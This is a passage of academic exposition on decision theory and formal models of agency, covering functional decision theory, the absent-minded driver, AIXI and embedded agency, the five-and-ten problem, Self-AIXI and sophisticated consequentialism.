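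Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with an argument that causal theorists can accept. Suppose someone offers a causal agent a binding commitment to take only box B before the predictor makes a prediction, and another not to smoke before any cancer has spread. The agent will accept the first because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. This shows that the two cases differ in a way that matters to a causal agent beforehand, but not that the difference should still matter to her once the predictor has gone.

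A functional agent's choice can extend to situations she isn't in. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who will release a damaging secret unless the agent pays $1,000. The release would cost the agent $1,000,000 and would hurt the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer predicts payment from someone who would refuse. An agent whose procedure outputs "pay" always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent whose procedure outputs "refuse" receives it with probability e and then loses $1,000,000, for an expected loss of $1,000,000e. So a functional agent refuses if e is below 0.001, even after she has received the threat and refusing is certain to cost her $1,000,000.

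Functional decision theory also bears on the case of Professor Procrastinate. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who would gain a great deal by getting fit but dislikes each visit to the gym. A causal agent skips today's visit, because going today won't make her go next week. A functional agent sees that she will face the same decision next week and reach the same conclusion, so she treats her choice as deciding all the visits at once. Her later actions are then part of what she is choosing now, even if today's intention doesn't influence them, whereas a securitist would count them only if it did.

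### Who receives the benefit?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill uses a thought experiment to press the point about situations the agent isn't in. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so you can't set an example for anyone.

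Functional decision theory recommends the left box because, if your procedure outputs "left", there is almost certainly no bomb, and you save $100. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should recommend the best option to someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to, and that choosing the left box violates this principle.

A defender can say that the procedure does well in nearly every case where it runs. But only people who find no bomb save the $100, and you have found one. You may be the only person who ever faces the problem, in which case nobody saves the $100. A ranking that puts burning first for the sake of those cases serves something other than the person choosing, although Yudkowsky and Soares present the theory as a way for an agent to get more of what *she* wants.

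The undated essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes an impasse between the two sides over cases like these and proposes understanding the theory in terms of commitment. This makes the advice easier to accept, because the chooser is then a planner who doesn't yet know whether she will find a bomb and who could sensibly accept a tiny risk of burning to save $100. But it doesn't explain why the person in front of the bomb should act as if she were still in the planner's position, which is what McClennen and Seidenfeld disagreed about in Frieda's case.

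Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, shows that copies can cooperate without being counted as a single agent. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner serves 1 year if both stay silent and 5 if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. A selfish causal agent confesses. If she cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own, however, she compares total years served. When the copy stays silent, the two serve 2 years in total if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. When the copy confesses, the total is 10 either way. A causal agent with these preferences therefore stays silent, because silence is never worse and sometimes better.

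Schwarz changes whose good the agent's utilities measure, but the agent still chooses a single action. She would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor has no stake in the money. Schwarz doesn't consider this a serious problem, because he thinks such predictors almost never appear in a world like ours, whereas situations like the prisoners' are common.

### What program are you?

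To apply functional decision theory, an agent has to know which other systems run her procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same sums and write them differently. The foreign calculator is physically the same on both interpretations. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure also depends on how we interpret its outputs, and that the theory's advice to take one box therefore depends on this too.

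The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar problem with the question "What program are you?" At one extreme, we can describe every physical object as running the same program, the laws of physics, on different data. An agent who chose that program's output would be choosing what everything does. At the other extreme, we can count every difference between two people as a difference in their programs, so that hardly anybody shares a program. Yudkowsky and Soares need a description between these, on which Lefty and Righty run one procedure even if one faces a blue wall and the other a green one.

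For exact copies in identical rooms, this worry doesn't seem very serious. Any reasonable way of interpreting one woman's movements as "cooperate" will give the same result for the other. The worry is harder to answer when the agent faces a predictor. MacAskill points out that she might go by something as crude as nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English both. She could then beat chance without modelling the agent's reasoning. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, even though people who take one still end up richer, which is the usual reason for taking one.

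Some cases fall between the lesion and the predictor. Suppose that a physical condition makes people take one box and also, through a chain of ordinary causes, puts money in box B. This is like the lesion, so a functional agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that the chain includes a person who checks for the condition and fills the box if she finds it. She has made a prediction, so presumably the agent should take one box. We can make this person gradually less sophisticated until she is only a mechanism. MacAskill argues that at some point the advice has to switch because of a tiny physical change, which is hard to believe.

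One reply is that causal decision theory also needs an account of identity, to determine which options are the agent's. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, we could identify the chooser with both prisoners and give her four options, one for each pair of actions. Causal theorists give her two, cooperate and defect, but that restriction doesn't follow from the causal formula.

The reply is correct but incomplete. As we have seen, the options in A depend on what kind of agent is choosing, and different views of the agent can change what Pettit's book reviewer should do. But a causal theorist can at least appeal to what a decision causes. One prisoner's decision moves her own hand and not the other's, however we describe her program. Where causal influence is unclear, as with what the reviewer will do in later weeks, we can check whether her intentions tend to last. It is less clear what we would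 check to find out whether a predictor shares your procedure.

Schwarz's main objection would remain even if we knew exactly where the procedure runs. A procedure that outputs "cooperate" in a given situation does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it outputs "defect" means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to work out what else would be true if it did, and they acknowledge this as their largest open problem. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the procedure outputs "defect" would imply both that box B contains a million and that it contains nothing.

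It also isn't clear how much of the procedure changes when we imagine it giving a different output. Suppose the procedure outputs one thing in this problem and another in a second problem. Schwarz asks whether we can imagine a different output in this problem while keeping the second output fixed. If we can't, the agent may have to choose an action because of the advantages of a different action in a different problem. So we would need to know how many kinds of decision she is making, as well as how many copies are making them.

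Yudkowsky and Soares answer that causal theorists have a similar difficulty. A deterministic agent can do only one thing, yet causal theory requires her to imagine doing something else. If she can't control what her procedure outputs, they argue, she can't control what her body does either. Schwarz would reject the comparison. When we imagine someone taking one box, he says, we can imagine a possible situation in which she has decided to take one box, without having to imagine that a mathematical function has a different value.

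Schwarz therefore suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this". Some possible agents do choose it, so the supposition is not impossible. It would also limit the choice to the agent's own dispositions, which functional decision theory doesn't do. In Schwarz's example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so the theory recommends having children. His father made his decision before the man was born, and only a very broad understanding of "my decision" would include it.

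### The absent-minded driver

A decision procedure can run twice without a predictor or a copying machine. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second takes him home (worth 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

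Suppose first that he can't randomise. He can't plan to leave at the second exit only, so his choice is between always exiting, worth 0, and always continuing, worth 1. He plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things, yet he now prefers to abandon his plan. If he then reasons that he would have left at the first exit for the same reason, he will conclude that he must be at the first exit now and should continue after all.

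Randomising helps him but doesn't remove the puzzle. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. With this plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two out of three trips. When he arrives at an exit, he can therefore assign probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first.

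Suppose he now reconsiders p and thinks that his new value will apply here and at any exit still to come. If this is the first exit, the value is 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, he gets 4 by leaving and 1 by continuing, which comes to 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. So he expects

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. But a driver who used 1/3 on every trip would average only 1, less than the 4/3 he would average using 2/3.

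Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that at one exit the driver can determine only what he does there, so he should hold the other act fixed at 2/3. If this is the first exit and he continues, he will reach the second, where he has a 2/3 chance of getting 1 and a 1/3 chance of getting 4. That is worth 2. So

EU(continue) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

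EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

He has no reason to depart from the plan. If he expected to continue at the other exit with probability r, continuing here would be better for any r below 2/3, and leaving would be better for any r above it. So 2/3 is the only probability he can expect to use at the other exit without having a reason to use a different one here.

The first driver counts two acts as his own, this one and the next, and the second driver counts one. The first driver still leaves out any choice he has already made. If he is at the second exit, he takes it for granted that he got past the first, so he values that case at 4 − 3p, even though someone who uses p = 1/3 gets past the first exit on only a third of his trips. If he instead thinks of himself as choosing what his procedure does at *every* exit, including one he may already have passed, and counts each trip once, the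 value is 4p − 3p² again and he keeps to 2/3. Including more in "my action" therefore doesn't always take an agent further from the best plan. A functional agent treats her copy or her predictor in the same way.

The first driver's figure of 0.6 is also a problem because he calculated it by assuming that he used 2/3 at the first exit. If he always reasons as he does now, he should expect to have used his new value there too, which changes the probability and therefore the best p. The only value of p that is still best after this correction is 4/9, which means leaving with probability 5/9. The economist Barton Lipman discusses this approach. It is consistent, but its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is still less than that of the driver's original plan.

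Replying to Aumann, Hart and Perry and several others in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should believe that changing what he does at this exit is no evidence about what he does in identical circumstances at the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry themselves say that he must follow the same reasoning at both exits. At 2/3 that claim doesn't conflict with this belief, since the driver has nothing to gain by changing. Away from 2/3 it does, because he has to imagine acting differently at one exit while his reasoning stays the same at both.

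Itzhak Gilboa goes further and treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. This makes it natural to hold the other agent's act fixed, but it also allows one agent to always leave while the other always continues. They get home, for a payoff of 4, if the one who continues acts first, and they get 0 otherwise, so their average is 2. The real driver can't do this because he can't tell which of the two agents he is, just as the two robots couldn't follow the best plan without knowing their rooms. Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that several analyses are reasonable, and that the standard description of the problem doesn't settle what a driver at an exit can control.

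### When does choosing from the inside match the best plan?

The driver's plan passes the test of holding his other acts fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always does, whatever the payoffs. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach to games with several players and shows that every finite game has at least one solution of this kind.

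A bad plan can also pass. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 3. The best plan is to continue at both exits. But consider a driver who expects to leave at every exit, so he must be at the first one. If he continued here and left at the next, he would get 0, so he leaves and gets 1. As long as he holds the other act fixed, he never finds a reason to change. A driver who thought he was choosing for both exits would see that he could get 3. According to Aumann, Hart and Perry, an absent-minded driver can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage, so on their view nothing he could work out on the road would help him.

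The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld have studied, with several colleagues, when a first-person choice, made from inside the situation, agrees with the best plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares the best plan with two kinds of first-person choice, which assign probabilities to one's location differently. Generalised thirding counts every visit to an exit, so the original driver's probability of being at the first exit is 0.6. Generalised double halving counts every trip once and divides it equally among the exits it reaches. One trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two reach both, so the driver's probability of being at the first exit is 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

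Tewolde and colleagues pair double halving with evidential decision theory. An evidential driver takes his choice at one exit as a sign that he chooses the same at the other, so he evaluates p for both. Because each trip now counts once, he gets a value of 4p − 3p², as in the bar, and keeps to 2/3. With the changed payoffs, he finds the plan worth 3. If he combined the same evidential reasoning with 0.6 and the original payoffs, he would count twice each trip that reaches both exits, and would value his plan at 1.6 instead of 4/3. So the driver can agree with his plan by treating one act as his and counting visits, or by treating both acts as linked and counting trips, but he goes wrong if he mixes the two methods.

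Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply a similar idea to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, then the agent should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. Call it s, and suppose for simplicity that the simulation always matches what the real agent does. If she is the simulation, taking only box B *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real agent, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. By the causal formula, she should take only box B if

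1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s)

which is true whenever s is above 1/1001. She doesn't have to suppose anything impossible or think of herself as acting in two places. Like Lewis's amnesiac in the library, she chooses one action without knowing where in the world it is.

The simulated agent must also care about money that only the real agent will receive. If she wants it for *herself*, and thinks of herself as whoever is having this thought, she has no reason to give up $1,000 for someone else's benefit. The argument fails if the predictor only checks whether the agent is Scottish, because then there is no simulation that she might be.

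## How do formal models of agency represent the agent's own action?

Anyone who builds a formal model of agency has to decide whether the agent chooses a movement, a policy or the output of a program, because some symbol must stand for the action and something must determine that symbol's value. We can therefore compare these models by what in the mathematics makes an action the agent's own.

### Actions that come from outside

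In Leonard Savage's 1950s model, an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it maps both rain and dry weather to "dry and encumbered". Leaving it maps rain to "wet" and dry weather to "dry and unencumbered". The agent appears in neither function. A function that keeps her dry and unencumbered in all weather also counts as an act in Savage's theory, even though she can't perform it. An action is hers in this model only if we include it in her list of options.

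AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, exchanges signals with its environment in a loop. It sends an action, receives an observation and a reward, and sends another action. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program q that could be producing what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight. With one step left, it takes the action a with the highest value of

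V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · r(q, a)

where ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, r(q, a) is the reward that q returns when it receives a, and the sum runs over the programs that fit everything observed so far. Suppose only two programs fit, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program pays 1 for pressing a button and the longer one pays 3 for waiting, pressing is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.6, so AIXI presses. With more steps left, it works out the best later actions in the same way.

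AIXI's action is an input to the environment program q, and nothing inside q produces it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he isn't in the game. They call such agents "dualistic" and contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the environment she is trying to change. Emmy's action is itself a fact about that environment, and she will take only one, so it isn't clear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the others.

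AIXI couldn't be in Emmy's position even in principle. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI or another agent like it.

### Choosing as an intervention

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the agent inside the environment it models. The environment has a hidden state s, which the agent can't observe. This state may influence both the agent's action a and what it experiences next, e. They represent these influences as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities follow the arrows:

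P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The factor P(a | s), which has no counterpart in AIXI, represents the action as an event with causes, so the action can be evidence of those causes. For example, looking at cat pictures may be both a way to procrastinate and evidence of bad air in the room.

An evidential agent keeps this factor and uses it to update its beliefs about s. A causal agent treats choosing as an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(a). To calculate what follows from do(a), we delete P(a | s), set the action to a wherever else it appears, and leave the rest of the model alone. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points to the action. The two theories then differ only in the probability they give to the hidden state:

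P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

Suppose that half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats and lowers their utility by 10 through ill health. Someone hands an agent a kitten, and petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%.

| | Pet the kitten | Don't pet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential** | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) = −2 |
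| **Causal** | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |

The evidential agent leaves the kitten alone and the causal agent pets it, as with the smoking lesion. In the causal model, an action is the agent's own because the agent ignores the action's other causes while choosing it. This applies only to the present action, since Everitt and colleagues have all their agents treat *past* actions as evidence. The causal agent should therefore be 80% confident that it is infected once it has petted the kitten.

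The causal agent's choice also depends on how we draw the graph. Everitt and colleagues show that we can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probabilities of actions and experiences. In the merged model, illness follows petting 80% of the time, so the causal agent gets the same figures as the evidential one and refuses to pet the kitten. They consider it an open problem how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. So cutting the links between an action and its causes makes the action the agent's own only if we have already identified those causes correctly.

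### The next action or the whole policy

When an agent acts several times, it needs a policy, which specifies an action for every history it might experience. Everitt and colleagues find that evidential decision theory then has two versions. An action-evidential agent updates its beliefs only on the action it is about to take, while a policy-evidential agent updates on its whole future policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. They describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

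To see how these can disagree, suppose the agent can first pay 4 to see a doctor, who removes the parasite. If he doesn't go, he is certain to meet a kitten when healthy but has only a 0.2 chance when infected. The other figures stay the same. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that he is infected.

Healthy and infected agents are equally likely to skip the doctor, so skipping it tells the action-evidential agent nothing about his health. He has a 0.4 chance of being infected and meeting no kitten. He has a 0.6 chance of meeting one, and after refusing to pet it he would put his chance of infection at 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

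0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

This is worse than −4, so he sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent also takes into account, before anything has happened, that he would refuse to pet a kitten. In the model, an agent who meets no kitten still answers "yes" or "no" at the second step, although nothing depends on it. His policy is to answer "no" in every case:

| If he skips the doctor | Probability | Chance that he answers "no" | Product |
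|---|---|---|---|
| **Infected, no kitten** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Infected, kitten** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| **Healthy, kitten** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 0.62, and the infected cases make up 0.22 of this. His chance of infection therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, and skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5, so he stays at home.

Causal theory doesn't split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next experience as intervening on the next action alone. This is because intervening on a later action cuts it off from the hidden state, so it gives no evidence about that state, and it comes too late to cause the next experience. The causal agent would pet any kitten he met. He values skipping the doctor at −4.4 and goes to see one.

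Policy-evidential theory might seem to let an agent make bad news less likely by planning to do something improbable after it. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans would fail because the agent wouldn't want to carry them out when the time came. But the idle answer in the first row of the table seems to be an exception. If the model assigned "yes" only a 0.2 chance there, the agent could plan to answer "yes", and the first product would fall to 0.08. His chance of infection would then be 0.2, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. Planning a meaningless answer would thus improve his opinion of his health, which probably takes the idea of "the kind of agent I am" too far.

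Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility their agents get. By this test, causal theory does badly in Newcomb's problem and both evidential theories do badly with the kitten. Everitt and colleagues also concede that none of these agents fully models itself. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of its own source code, the copy defects exactly when the agent does, but a causal graph doesn't show this link because it is logical.

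### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own source code could try to find such logical links by proving theorems. Demski and Garrabrant explain how this can go wrong even in a very easy decision. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The "universe" is a short program that pays whatever the agent takes. The agent is a program that knows the code of both, and it searches for proofs of sentences of this form:

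"If the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets y."

It takes the 5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, and the 10 if it runs out of time. We would expect it to take the 10, since taking the 5 doesn't really pay more.

However, it takes the 5 if it searches for long enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then goes as follows:

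1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the 5.
3. The universe will then pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent won't take the 10. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only logic and the two programs.
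6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent's reasoning is logically valid. The sentence "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true in the logician's sense of "if", because the agent never takes the 10. But to choose, the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the 10, and it would get 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's result a spurious proof. More thinking won't correct it, because the agent's own choice makes the sentence true.

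AIXI can't run into the five-and-ten problem, because no environment it considers contains the program that picks its action. The agent in that problem uses the same symbol for the output it is choosing and for a fact about the universe that it can prove. An evidential agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't evaluate taking it, because it would have to divide by the probability of that action, which is zero.

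We could make the agent search short proofs first and act on the first one that derives a payoff for each bill. It then takes the 10, because there is a very short proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10. But spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace the universe with a more complicated program that always pays the same amounts, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

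Another idea is to leave the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, since no program can be sure that its hardware works. This avoids dividing by zero, but it can produce absurd predictions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects terrible results on the right because it would be malfunctioning if it went there. If it always goes left for that reason, its reasoning is faulty, because it would avoid the right path even if that path were safe.

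The agent could also occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results, which is called epsilon-exploration. If it takes the other bill in 1% of rounds, it soon learns that taking the 10 gets it 10. After that, exploring costs it 5 cents a round on average. This only works if the agent can't predict when it will explore. One way to ensure this is a rule like Bob the rebel's, which makes the agent do something else if it is too sure what it will do.

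A less obvious problem with exploration is that it shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action for its usual reasons. Suppose an explorer applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing, so the explorer may learn that stealing is profitable. But an agent with a *policy* of stealing wouldn't get the job.

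The problem looks trivial only from the outside, where we can write a different agent that takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we have then already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, which solves most of the problem. The agent can't see this division from inside. Yet people take the $10, even when they think something absurd about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the 5". Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something we don't yet understand. That seems right, although people also can't search their own source code for proofs, which may be partly why they avoid the problem.

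### Trying out each action in a copy of the world

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) model agency on how people seem to deliberate. An agent builds a world-model, an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them. It makes one copy of this model for each option and represents itself taking that option in the copy. It then compares the results and performs the action with the highest expected utility.

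In one example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus uses the same weather forecast to evaluate both options. She needs a copy of the forecast so that the information remains available for the second evaluation after the first.

Copying is easy for a brain or an ordinary computer, but the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out a device that perfectly copies every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine correctly copies two states, 0 and 1. If it receives an equal combination of them, called a superposition, it produces a linked pair. When measured, both members are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. Two real copies would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often.

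Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system, without the processes that make large objects behave classically, can't build a world-model or use one to deliberate. Even if the environment supplied unlimited identical copies, no quantum operation could compare the simulated results and reliably carry out the better action.

In this argument, Adlam and colleagues assume that deliberation requires copying. A system could instead look up the best action in a stored table, but they answer that such a table would be impossibly large in a complicated environment. Their answer supports their view of agents like us, but it doesn't rule out simpler agents that don't deliberate.

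In this account, an action is the agent's own because the agent writes it into a copy of its model instead of working out whether it will occur. This is much like an intervention, and it keeps the agent from treating an action as impossible because it expects to do something else. But copying the model doesn't determine what else should change in the copy. When Lefty imagines cooperating, she could leave Righty's choice as it was, or she could change it too because Righty decides the same way she does.

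Adlam and colleagues also mention research on how the brain keeps track of a chosen movement. A copy of the motor command goes to other brain regions as a record of the intended action and its expected effects. Researchers think such mechanisms help people distinguish events they produce from other events, and have linked disruptions in these mechanisms to the disturbed sense of agency in schizophrenia. The record lets an agent recognise an action as its own after choosing it, which is similar to what the two robots needed when someone crossed their sensor cables.

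### Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats all its later actions as choices to plan now. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts them instead. Self-AIXI has beliefs about which environment it faces and separate beliefs about which policy it is following. It evaluates each available action by predicting what would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the best action, adds it to its record and updates its beliefs about its own policy.

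So Self-AIXI chooses its present action by maximising and predicts its later ones, much as Levi allows a deliberating agent to do. Suppose it is in Professor Procrastinate's position and wants the review written as much in the evening as in the morning. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 5. If Self-AIXI thinks it is 30% likely to write the review after accepting, it values accepting at 3, so it declines. But if it had accepted, it would have compared 10 with 0 and written the review. AIXI would have worked this out and accepted.

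Self-AIXI is supposed to correct such mistakes by observing itself. As it sees itself choosing well, it expects to choose well in future. Catt and colleagues argue that it eventually performs as well as AIXI. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers possible. It also assumes, roughly, that this policy doesn't fall much further short of the best policy after actions the agent avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that this second assumption holds outside some exotic cases.

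If Procrastinate always declines, he may never find out that he would have written the review, which is why an assumption of this sort matters. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), some of the proof's assumptions are unjustified, and Self-AIXI should sometimes explore at random. If Procrastinate occasionally accepted at random, he would see himself write the review and become more confident that he would do so again.

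Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, argue that Self-AIXI is still a dualistic agent, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions give it evidence only about its own policy, never about anyone else. This fits a remark in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that, under one definition of its action values, Self-AIXI is a kind of "one-step causal decision theorist".

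The agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have a single set of beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. Suppose such an agent faces its copy with the payoffs from the copy's dilemma, and considers four universes possible:

| Agent | Copy | Agent receives | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 | 0.45 |
| Cooperates | Defects | $0 | 0.05 |
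| Defects | Cooperates | $1,001,000 | 0.05 |
| Defects | Defects | $1,000 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, it can rule out the two universes in which it defects. The copy then cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth $900,000. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth $101,000, so the agent cooperates. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its copy would put the copy's chance of cooperating at 0.5 whichever action it chose. Cooperating would then be worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000, so it would defect.

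This is the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues, applied to beliefs about universes. Meulemans and colleagues choose it partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate, and partly because today's AI models also estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. They remark that each agent acts as if its actions decide which universe it lives in. An agent's action rules out every universe in which it acts otherwise, but doesn't change which universe is real. The agent picks the action that leaves the best universes.

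Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to choose. The full planner ignores its predictions about itself and looks for the best policy for all future steps, so it chooses its later actions along with the present one. The one-step planner chooses only the present action and predicts the later ones, as Self-AIXI does. Meulemans and colleagues show that with further assumptions the one-step planner converges to the full planner.

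Both planners need beliefs that include the true universe, which is difficult because the true universe contains the agent. If we add the agent's policy to the universes it considers, its beliefs change, which may change its policy, so we have to add the new one. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by using mathematical devices that can answer questions about programs that use the same devices. They can then prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth.

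The full planner also has to give every possible action a nonzero probability to avoid dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues note that including one completely random universe among the possibilities guarantees this. But Demski and Garrabrant's worry about the cosmic ray still seems to apply. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem is 99% sure that it will take the 5. It gives probability 0.009 to universes in which a fault makes it grab the 10 and drop it down a drain, and 0.001 to universes in which it takes the 10 and keeps it. Given that it takes the 10, it expects only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it takes the 5.

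The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only predictions about what actually happens, and the agent never takes the 10. An agent that cared enough about later rounds might try the 10 once to see what it pays. If there is only one round, the agent has no reason to experiment and takes the 5.

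## Should an agent choose its way of choosing by the consequences?

An agent that argues itself into taking the $5 would have done better to grab the larger bill without thinking, so its way of deciding cost it money. Deliberating is also an action, and it takes time and effort, so we can apply the choice rule to it and ask which way of deciding has the best consequences. The best way sometimes does not use the rule.

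### Judging actions and choosing them

Suppose Nora's friends often ask her for help. If she works out each time what would do the most good, the results are worth 10 on average, but she loses 2 in time and worry, which leaves 8. If she says yes out of habit, the results are worth 9 and she loses nothing in deciding, so the habit is better by the choice rule.

The rule can serve as a criterion that determines which actions are right, whether or not anyone has worked them out, or as a decision procedure that Nora could follow when a friend calls. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, calls the criterion "objective consequentialism" and the view that we should always try to follow the procedure "subjective consequentialism". His "sophisticated consequentialist" aims to live the life with the best results, using whatever ways of deciding lead to it.

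Calculating can also interfere with what we are trying to do. Railton describes a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, and a tennis player who plays badly because he is obsessed with winning. The player improves by learning to love the game for its own sake, though he would have stopped trying to love it that way if it hadn't helped him win. Pettit adds that calculation makes some goods impossible to give. If a friend helps you move only after working out that this promotes the general good, you get the help, but he hasn't acted out of friendship. Utilitarians have long accepted this. In the nineteenth century, John Austin wrote that no sound utilitarian expected a lover to kiss his mistress with the common good in mind.

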